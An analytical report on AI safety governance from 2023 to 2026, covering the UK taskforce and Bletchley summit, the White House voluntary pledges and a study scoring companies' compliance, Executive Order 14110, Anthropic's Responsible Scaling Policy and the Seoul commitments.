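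Hogarth appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September, eleven weeks into the post, when the taskforce had just become the Frontier AI Taskforce. He said its core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to judge the models. On arrival he had found one machine learning researcher in the department, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the minister. He now had ten people with frontier expertise, although private employers offered ten times the pay. He called the companies' own safety tests an earnest effort, but said the state should not leave the companies "marking their own homework". The team would look first at whether models could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks.

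He was no less worried about the technology. He thought it was underhyped, described a race between companies and countries, and told the peers to allow for the compute used for a model to grow up to a millionfold within a decade. In April he had wanted governments to respond to such growth by controlling the hardware, but in September he spoke of hiring people who could test the resulting models. He came closest to addressing the pace of development when he warned, in discussing open models, that openness can speed up the whole system when capabilities are already ahead of safety.

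It is unclear whether Hogarth had changed his mind. As chair of a taskforce that reported to the prime minister, he could hardly campaign for a policy the prime minister had not adopted. He may also have thought that a government needs people who understand the models before it can restrict them wisely. Financial interest is not an obvious explanation, because he worked unpaid and was selling valuable holdings in AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest, a sale he called "reasonably expensive".

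The taskforce's budget probably limited what it could achieve. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that £100 million over five years was "not a lot of money" beside a public research budget of about £7 billion a year. By Hogarth's count, at least eight organisations trying to build general AI had raised $20 billion in 2023.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October

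A week before the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, read out in full the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious that even an unlikely risk deserved attention, particularly when the biggest developers were warning of it.

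Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate. He said Britain believed in innovation and would "always have a presumption to encourage it", and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". When reporters pressed him afterwards, he said the government should first build its understanding and then "move to something more practical down the line", according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough.

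The Future of Life Institute had started from the same ignorance and concluded that companies should stop, whereas Sunak concluded that Parliament should wait, which let the companies carry on. They disagreed over who has to prove their case first. Sunak had a fair point about badly aimed laws, as the trouble over defining "more powerful than GPT-4" had shown. But his approach is safe only if governments learn about a danger before it arrives. He gave no reason to expect this, and he said himself that AI was developing at "breath taking speed".

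In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that we do not understand AI and its effects "overly bleak", since researchers had done much to explain how AI works and to reduce its social and ethical risks. His argument is more persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, such as automated decisions about people, than for the frontier models that most worried Sunak, because even developers could not always predict those models' abilities. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, complained to City AM that the government still had no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. Such regulation would not necessarily involve a pause.

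The speech does not mention a pause, a moratorium or a slowdown. Sunak accepted the speed of development and wanted understanding to keep up with it. A pause would also have conflicted with the last third of the speech, which was about attracting AI companies to Britain and included almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. Sandle (2023), in *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks*, reported that Sunak hoped to give Britain a leading role after Brexit, between the United States, China and the EU. According to Heale, some in Downing Street also thought his fluency on technology could win votes. Britain wanted both to host AI companies and to lead on AI safety, which gave it good reason to prefer testing to a pause.

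The AI Safety Institute he announced fitted this position. He said that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The institute would therefore examine new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, but it would not decide whether companies could release them.

On 2 November the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still in the chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* states its mission as preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances. Its first task was to have tests ready before the next generation of models came out in 2024, though nothing obliged the companies to wait if the tests were late. The government promised the institute's researchers priority access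 to a new national supercomputer, and agreed partnerships with the American institute and with Singapore.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Inflection all welcomed the institute, as did senior figures at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Nobody had obtained that sort of agreement for a pause. One reason is surely that the institute would not stop any company from developing its next model. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave a substantive reason, which was that managing the risks depends on governments being able to measure what models can do. Even without powers of its own, the institute could be a first step towards a regulator.

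### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, including ministers, company heads, academics and civil society representatives. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given as the summit closed, Sunak (2023) claimed four achievements: a joint declaration, a scientific report on the risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a plan to test models before release, and further summits in South Korea and France. The report, which Sunak modelled on the UN's climate science panel, later became the *International AI Safety Report*.

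Sunak had worked hard on the wording of the declaration. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he wanted other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention extinction, though, and it refers to "unintended issues of control", whereas Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control completely.

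The commitments are modest, and a state could keep all of them without restricting any company. The signatories resolve to cooperate more closely to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" on them, to support an international network of research on frontier safety, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024. Each will develop its own policies based on risk, and they accept that these "may differ based on national circumstances". They suggest that such policies include more openness from developers, tools for testing, and expertise inside government. They also say countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. They say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of unusually powerful systems, but only encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce the dangers.

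The declaration discusses pace in one sentence, which cites the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and accelerating investment as reasons why understanding the risks is especially urgent. This is the same reasoning Sunak used. The text does not consider whether the signatories might slow the rate of change.

The testing plan was more practical, and fewer governments took part. Ten countries and the EU agreed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments would build their ability to evaluate models "depending on their circumstances", and the companies would support independent testing of their next models. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that there were few details about the promised early access to models. Sunak conceded that "binding requirements"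 would probably be needed, but preferred to move quickly without laws for the moment, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

Some of those present wanted more. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and left for later summits:

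- Several participants thought that governments would in time have to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law.
- Some suggested that governments treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves it safe. This could apply to all current models, or only to those that pass a certain level of capability. A model would then have to get through "gates" before deployment.
- Some wanted governments to test models during training as well, including early in a training run.

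The second suggestion would amount to a conditional pause on deployment and, like the open letter, would place the burden of proof on the developer. The third would let officials see a model while there was still time to stop the training run, although the summary includes no proposal to give them the power to stop it. The idea of stopping therefore did come up at Bletchley, as a check that a dangerous model might fail, but it did not appear in the declaration.

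According to the summary, participants also expected "considerably more powerful models" within a year and saw a narrow window for action. Hogarth had seen a narrow window in April too and had wanted governments to use it to control the chips, but at Bletchley they used it to prepare tests.

### Why China's signature mattered

Sandle reported that, a week before the summit, Sunak could not say whether anyone from China would come. Critics at home thought he should not have invited China, and others thought no agreement with it was possible. After China signed, Sunak said that "both were wrong". He argued that a serious strategy for AI safety has to begin with all the leading AI powers.

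The Bletchley Declaration showed that China and the United States would sign the same description of AI's dangers, including the word "catastrophic". This matters to the case for a pause because governments that cannot agree that a danger exists are unlikely to agree on a burdensome way of avoiding it. Eric Schmidt's objection that a pause would only help China assumes that China would never join one. The declaration does not disprove that assumption, since signing it required no sacrifice from China.

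Hogarth had already doubted in his essay that China would race ahead. He argued that the Communist Party values stability too much to let a company build a system more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American controls on chip exports would hold China back anyway. The first argument is a guess about how the party would see its interests, though China's April draft rules on generative AI are consistent with it. The second depended on the export controls working.

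China joined in describing the risks at the summit but had no part in the only arrangement for examining actual models. Neither China nor any Chinese developer is listed among the parties to that testing plan, which Sunak attributed to "like-minded governments and AI companies". This gap is serious for an eventual pause because each side would need to know what the other was training, and the 2023 plan for gathering such knowledge covered only one side.

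The Americans also cooperated, but Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Washington did not want to hand much leadership to Britain, and pointed to Gina Raimondo's announcement of an American institute during the summit. This probably helped the testing plan, since most of the leading developers were American companies. For the same reason, Britain could not have slowed them by itself, whatever it said about pace.

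The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the Bletchley summit something of a coup for Sunak. It saw the summit as an improvement on the early days of the internet, when engineers built without security in mind and no such meeting took place. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* credited him with starting a conversation between governments about risks and rules, but added that technical and commercial forces were driving AI and that governments were "still playing catch-up".

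### What pause advocates asked for, and what they got

On 10 September, the Future of Life Institute sent leaders a draft "Declaration on AI Safety", with proposals for the summit's preparations, its programme and a roadmap for afterwards, according to *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Shortly before the summit, it added its own policy, which combined regulation with specific safety standards, and a scorecard comparing the main proposals for governing AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, wanted every concerned party to take part, with no "second-tier" participants, according to a Future of Life Institute press release (2023).

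The Existential Risk Observatory, a group in Amsterdam, still put a pause first. Its *AI Policy Proposals* (2023), published in the month of the summit, begins with "Implement an AI pause", followed by licences, mandatory evaluations, outside audits and the tracking of frontier hardware. It also proposes a ban on research into frontier capabilities.

| What advocates of a pause wanted in 2023 | What happened at Bletchley |
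|---|---|
| A halt to training beyond GPT-4's level | Nothing in the declaration |
| Proof of safety before release | Participants discussed it and left it for later summits |
| Mandatory outside audits | Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models |
| Tracking of specialised chips | Nothing in the declaration |
| An international declaration on AI safety | 28 governments and the EU signed one, on the nature of the risks |
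| A seat for every concerned party | China signed the declaration but is not listed in the testing plan |
| A process that continues afterwards | South Korea and France agreed to host further summits |

Advocates had the most success when they asked governments to recognise a danger or set up a process, and the least when they asked for limits on companies. They still had some reason to be pleased, because many people had dismissed the letter as science fiction in March, and in November the United States, China and the EU signed a text that accepted the possibility of catastrophe. But a government that had signed could now answer a demand for a pause by pointing to its new institute and the next summit.

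PauseAI, a campaign group, later cited the summit in its call for a pause. Joseph Miller, the director of its British branch, denied that his side wanted Britain to stop alone. He called for an international agreement and said that PauseAI expected "the country that hosted the Bletchley Park Summit to lead it, not duck it". The proposed pause would cover only the most powerful systems and last until there was clear consensus that developers could build them safely. The summit gives Britain some standing to convene such talks but does not oblige it to do so, because the signatories promised only to go on cooperating.

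### Present harms and the guest list

Many critics thought the summit focused on the wrong problems. The Institute for Government (2023) reported complaints beforehand about "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". At a Royal Society event on 25 October, a panel of experts said that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from harms already happening, according to Computer Weekly. Unions objected that Sunak's light-touch approach was failing to protect workers from exploitation, as Morning Star reported in *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023). DAIR had made a similar criticism of the open letter in the spring, so opponents of a pause often opposed what replaced it for the same reason.

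In the House of Lords, Baroness Harding had already pointed out to Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Hogarth asked for patience, said that more members would follow, and mentioned a practising family doctor who could speak for patients. He called the focus on national security "a sequencing challenge", arguing that the team should deal first with cyber and biological attacks because they could do so much damage.

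The UK government replied in the chair's summary that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones, and that participants wanted false information, crime, bias and threats to elections tackled with the same energy and urgency. The declaration calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa. On the guest list, the government told the UK Parliament that it had collected views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" before the summit. The summary mentions preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK.

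The first part of this answer is partly convincing. Present harms took up a good share of the discussion, and the new institute's remit included bias and misinformation. But the declaration describes a wider set of problems than its agenda addresses. The agenda is for frontier risk, and the testing plan concerned frontier models. The answer about participation is weaker. Hundreds of people were asked for their views beforehand, but this did not give them a say in the text, whereas the chief executives of the companies whose models were under discussion took part on the second day.

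## The White House pledges of July 2023 and how far companies kept them

The US government began by asking the companies what to do. On 4 May 2023, six weeks after the open letter, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House. President Biden dropped in and told them he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The readout by the White House (2023) lists three subjects: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and security against attackers. It does not mention a pause. In July, the companies made promises on all three subjects.

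### Licences before the Senate

On 16 May, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government might combine "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above some level of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Licensing development would let an agency refuse permission before a model was trained, rather than only block its release afterwards. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman had in mind an American or a global agency.

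Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, wanted a cabinet-level organisation for AI and a review of models by independent scientists before wide release, as in a clinical trial. He summed up the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us". Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She asked for rules on particular uses of AI, strictest where the danger was greatest, and opposed "regulating the technology itself". Her approach works for a biased hiring tool, which harms people only when an employer uses it, but less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that danger exists as soon as the model does, whatever its intended use.

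Senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, favoured a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Durbin also warned that the Senate's founders had designed it to "slow things down", and Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress" and that he hoped for voluntary action. Nine weeks later the White House announced voluntary commitments from the companies, which included the testing Altman had proposed but no licensing requirement.

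### Eight promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the pledges on 21 July 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an unofficial copy of the government's fact sheet. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Elon Musk had signed the open letter, but FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that his company xAI was never publicly identified as a signatory of the pledges.

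The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. **Red-team their models**, which means having staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
2. **Share information** with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
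3. **Protect unreleased weights** against thieves and disloyal employees.
4. **Reward outsiders** who find and report flaws.
5. **Mark AI-generated audio and images**, so that people can recognise them.
6. **Publish a report** on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, the uses it is fit for and the results of safety tests.
7. **Give priority to research** on bias, privacy and other risks to society.
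8. **Build frontier systems** that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these promises limits training, and the eighth commits companies to building more AI systems. The first commits them to testing, but it doesn't require them to hold a model back, however bad the results. The detailed testing commitments cover major public releases, so a company could use a model internally without doing those tests.

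The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. The open letter had asked companies not to go beyond GPT-4, while the July pledges set out how they would behave once they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the test for the September signatories to models more powerful than the company's own best. Without that change, a company that never caught up with GPT-4 would have had to do very little.

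Mustafa Suleyman, whose company Inflection had signed, called the pledges a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on its way.

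### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*), two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order made parts of the pledges legally binding on the biggest developers. Biden did not need Congress for this because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

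The main new duty concerned very large training runs. Any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or intended to, had to tell the federal government about:

- the training itself, under way or planned, and how the company was protecting it;
- who held the model's weights and how they were guarding them;
- the results of red-teaming.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also required owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about twelve days, though real training never runs at a cluster's theoretical maximum.

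The order required companies to tell officials about large training runs at the planning stage, earlier than the pledges, under which the public would learn about a model at its release. A government would need this information to impose a pause, and the Future of Life Institute had asked for something like it in April. But the order gave officials no power to refuse a run, and officials depended on companies to count their own computation honestly. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

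Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. He did not need anyone's consent because Congress had never put the duty into a statute. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the pledges, and by their own terms they still applied, because no federal regulation had replaced them.

Whether the companies still felt bound is less clear. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the pledges. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce talked about working with policymakers or about good standards in general, but did not clearly commit to keeping the pledges.

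### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues were the first to check comprehensively whether companies had kept the promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored every company on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

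Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which seems generous because companies earned about half of all the points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Some of the disagreement came from the commitments themselves, since it is hard to say what would prove that a company had "empowered" its trust and safety team.

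The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of frontier models, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, because it counted as sharing information with other companies, but this explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better, which is plausible, since the White House had been talking to four of them since May. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company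 would have done without any pledge.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% | 0 | 5 |
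| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Security of weights | 3 | 23% | 1 | 10 |

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, but the average overstates their performance because eight of the 16 received full scores for having no flagship model that made such content. The other eight averaged 84%, still the highest figure for any commitment. All 16 companies described in their public reports what their models could do, but they had a commercial incentive to do so.

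Companies did much worse on promises that exposed them to outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by giving the new American safety institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to document red-teaming for every listed risk. The evidence for red-teaming is uneven, though. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but earned no point for them because it had not said which risks they covered, while Stability AI earned a point for taking part in a joint event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

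The overall score also depends on how the indicators are averaged. Each indicator counts equally, so the commitment on public reports, which has seven, counts more than twice as much as the one on securing model weights, which has three. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average would fall to 49%.

### One score worked through

OpenAI's score for the security of its weights shows how this worked in practice. The commitment has three indicators:

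1. *Does the company store and handle weights in a secure environment?* OpenAI had described secure research environments built to protect them. One point.
2. *Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?* The researchers found no evidence of one. No point.
3. *Does it limit access to the people who need it?* OpenAI had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. One point.

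Anthropic also scored 67%, or two points out of three, with a different pair of points. It had disclosed a programme against insider threats, but lost the point for access because its policy mentioned tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to weights. The two companies may well have been doing the same things and describing them differently.

Palantir was the only company with full marks for securing model weights, which it received by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. The paper treats this score inconsistently. The introduction gives an average of 17% for the commitment and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero, while the results section gives 22.9% and the score tables credit Palantir with all three points. Weight security has the lowest average of all the commitments under either figure.

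A company that scores zero here may still protect its model weights, since it has good reason not to tell thieves how it does so. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that for each of the three indicators at least one company disclosed something, so the others could probably disclose more.

The same problem affects most of the scorecard, because only the sixth of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have scored badly on the other seven despite keeping them in private, or scored well by publishing a policy it then ignored. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned its point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there.

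Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show whether the pledges changed what the companies did. Its coverage also ends three weeks before Trump revoked the executive order, so it does not include how they behaved under a less interested administration. The best available cross-check is a 2024 survey by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done and heard back from six. The survey also found progress on red-teaming and watermarks and less on outside reporting of flaws, but it too relied on the companies' word.

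### Arguments over the pledges

The White House secured the pledges eleven weeks after the first meeting with the chief executives, whereas the EU's AI Act took nearly three years to get from proposal to the European Parliament's final vote. The pledges also needed no votes in a Congress that showed little sign of legislating. The executive order later built on them by requiring developers to report red-teaming results and how they protected model weights. The largest developers could hardly call this unreasonable, since they had already made promises on both matters. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before a law fixes one of them.

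The pledges were weak because there was no penalty for breaking them and nobody had the job of checking. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include breaking a public promise, but it would struggle to prove a breach of something as vague as "protecting children". Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that these were not "game-changing commitments", and companies were probably going to work on much of the list anyway. A pledge can also do harm if it leads the public to believe wrongly that a company has changed.

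Anthony Aguirre called the pledges "not nearly up to the task", which is clearly right if the task was to slow AI development, because no company promised to slow down. The pledges have a mixed record of getting companies to test their models and report the results. Aguirre told Axios in September 2023 that he hoped for American legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no such law. The pledges were also meant to lead to government action, and the executive order that followed lasted less than fifteen months.

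Company promises therefore remained in use where their sponsors had expected laws to replace them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from American rules on medical devices to the EU's AI Act. Rost calls voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six, but also the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable models. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the scorecard's findings on monitoring are consistent with them.

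Some of the weakness could be fixed without Congress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as keeping them, fit each company's actual business, and require signatories to report publicly on what they have done, for instance after six months. A pledge could also set a level of danger at which a company must stop, as companies agreed to do at Seoul in 2024. Governments still use voluntary pledges, including the accord that Trump signed with six technology companies at the White House in September 2026.

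## Company promises to halt under stated conditions, 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023, three days before the open letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training if its models ever became more dangerous than its precautions could handle, though it saw no need to pause yet. People who disagreed about how close the danger was could all support such a promise, and it would not delay any training until the danger arrived.

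A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A *conditional halt* is a promise to delay training or release if those safeguards are missing, until they are in place. The idea came largely from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, and from Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. A reader quotes his formula in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place."

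### How Anthropic's first policy worked

1. **Name a dangerous capability.** Anthropic began with two. A model might help people cause a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons, or it might act and copy itself without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that would not have happened without the model.
2. **Set a threshold.** Anthropic defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested autonomy.
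3. **Test at intervals.** Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months.
4. **Require safeguards.** Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have experts attack the model for dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get serious help.
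5. **Halt if the safeguards are missing.** Anthropic would stop training until they were in place.

Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without any improvement in methods. A better algorithm therefore raises effective compute even if the number of chips stays the same. This made the policy less likely to become outdated than a fixed limit on training compute.

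The tests were meant to give a warning before the model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. (The units are invented, but the fourfold testing interval and the sixfold margin are Anthropic's.) A model tested at 99 passes, and the company may continue to 396 before it has to test again. The model then fails, but it would still need about one and a half times as much effective compute to become dangerous. With a sevenfold interval, training could have gone from 99 to 693 and passed the danger point without another test.

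After a warning, Anthropic would continue training only if the next level's security measures were already in place. Otherwise it would stop training and investigate. If it found that the tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the security was ready. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down access to the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

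Anthropic's policy went further than the White House pledges, but it relied on measurements that nobody yet knew how to make. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in some tests, and did not design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because the science was too immature to predict one with confidence. The margin matters much more than the three-day delay, because without it nothing ensures that a model is tested before it becomes dangerous.

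Anthropic also judged its own compliance, and nobody outside the company could order it to stop. It ran the tests and decided whether a warning was a false alarm. It could change the policy with its board's approval after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest.

### The dispute of autumn 2023

On 16 September, three days before Anthropic published its policy, the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about extinction discuss AI, opened its *Debate series* on whether to push for a pause.

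Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended this approach the following month in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). He welcomed campaigns for a pause but thought they lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". A good scaling policy would specify what a developer must stop doing, what evidence should make it stop, and what would allow it to resume. The open letter had left most of this to be settled during the pause. Hubinger did not think such policies were enough by themselves and hoped governments would eventually make them compulsory.

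Karnofsky took the problem as seriously as the people who wanted a pause. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the right course could plausibly be to spend "decades or more" either paused or alternating between small increases in scale and further pauses. That is far longer than six months. He preferred conditional policies because he expected them to attract wider support than an immediate pause, including from people who thought the risks were low, and so make good regulation easier to pass.

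Critics doubted that the policy amounted to a pause. In an online exchange titled *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, one participant defined a pause as a situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue and could not, and argued that the company could always work through its list of security measures and carry on. The critic was right about level 3, since Anthropic later met the requirements without stopping. The view in the exchange's title proved closer to the truth for the higher levels. By 2026 Karnofsky thought that meeting the requirements expected at those levels might require pausing for years, and Anthropic then changed the policy.

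A LessWrong reply to *RSPs are pauses done right* also warned that policymakers might get "a misleadingly positive impression". If defenders described an ideal policy with strict conditions and outside enforcement, officials might assume that the companies' actual policies were like that. Some campaigners went further and accused colleagues of endorsing these policies in public while privately believing that all progress towards general AI should stop. They thought such endorsements gave companies permission to continue and made it harder to ask governments for anything stronger.

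In another reply, a commenter on the Alignment Forum questioned Hubinger's preference for concrete demands. The commenter argued that such demands help only if they are the right ones, and that a field with poor measurements may end up regulating whatever it can measure. This objection has held up well, since Anthropic found two years later that its tests could neither rule out a danger nor confirm it.

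Both sides thought company promises were too weak by themselves. They disagreed about whether such promises would lead to binding rules or replace them.

### The promise at Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a similar promise at the AI summit in Seoul. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

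The word "develop" makes this promise much stronger than the White House pledges, because it covers training and models that never leave the company. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore keep the promise without ever halting by setting its thresholds very high. The clause also makes no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. A company that wanted such an exception would have to build it into its thresholds, for instance by counting only the danger its model adds to what others have already created.

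The signatories from North America were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Zhipu's signature was an advance, because no Chinese developer had joined the testing plan at Bletchley six months earlier. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI signed later.

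Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. Naver and Magic published theirs later that year, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 did so shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI produced only a draft. Some companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, published nothing comparable and faced no penalty.

### The first threshold and the revision of February 2026

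Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be of little help to someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. It had not shown that the model was dangerous. The safeguards were ready, so training did not have to stop.

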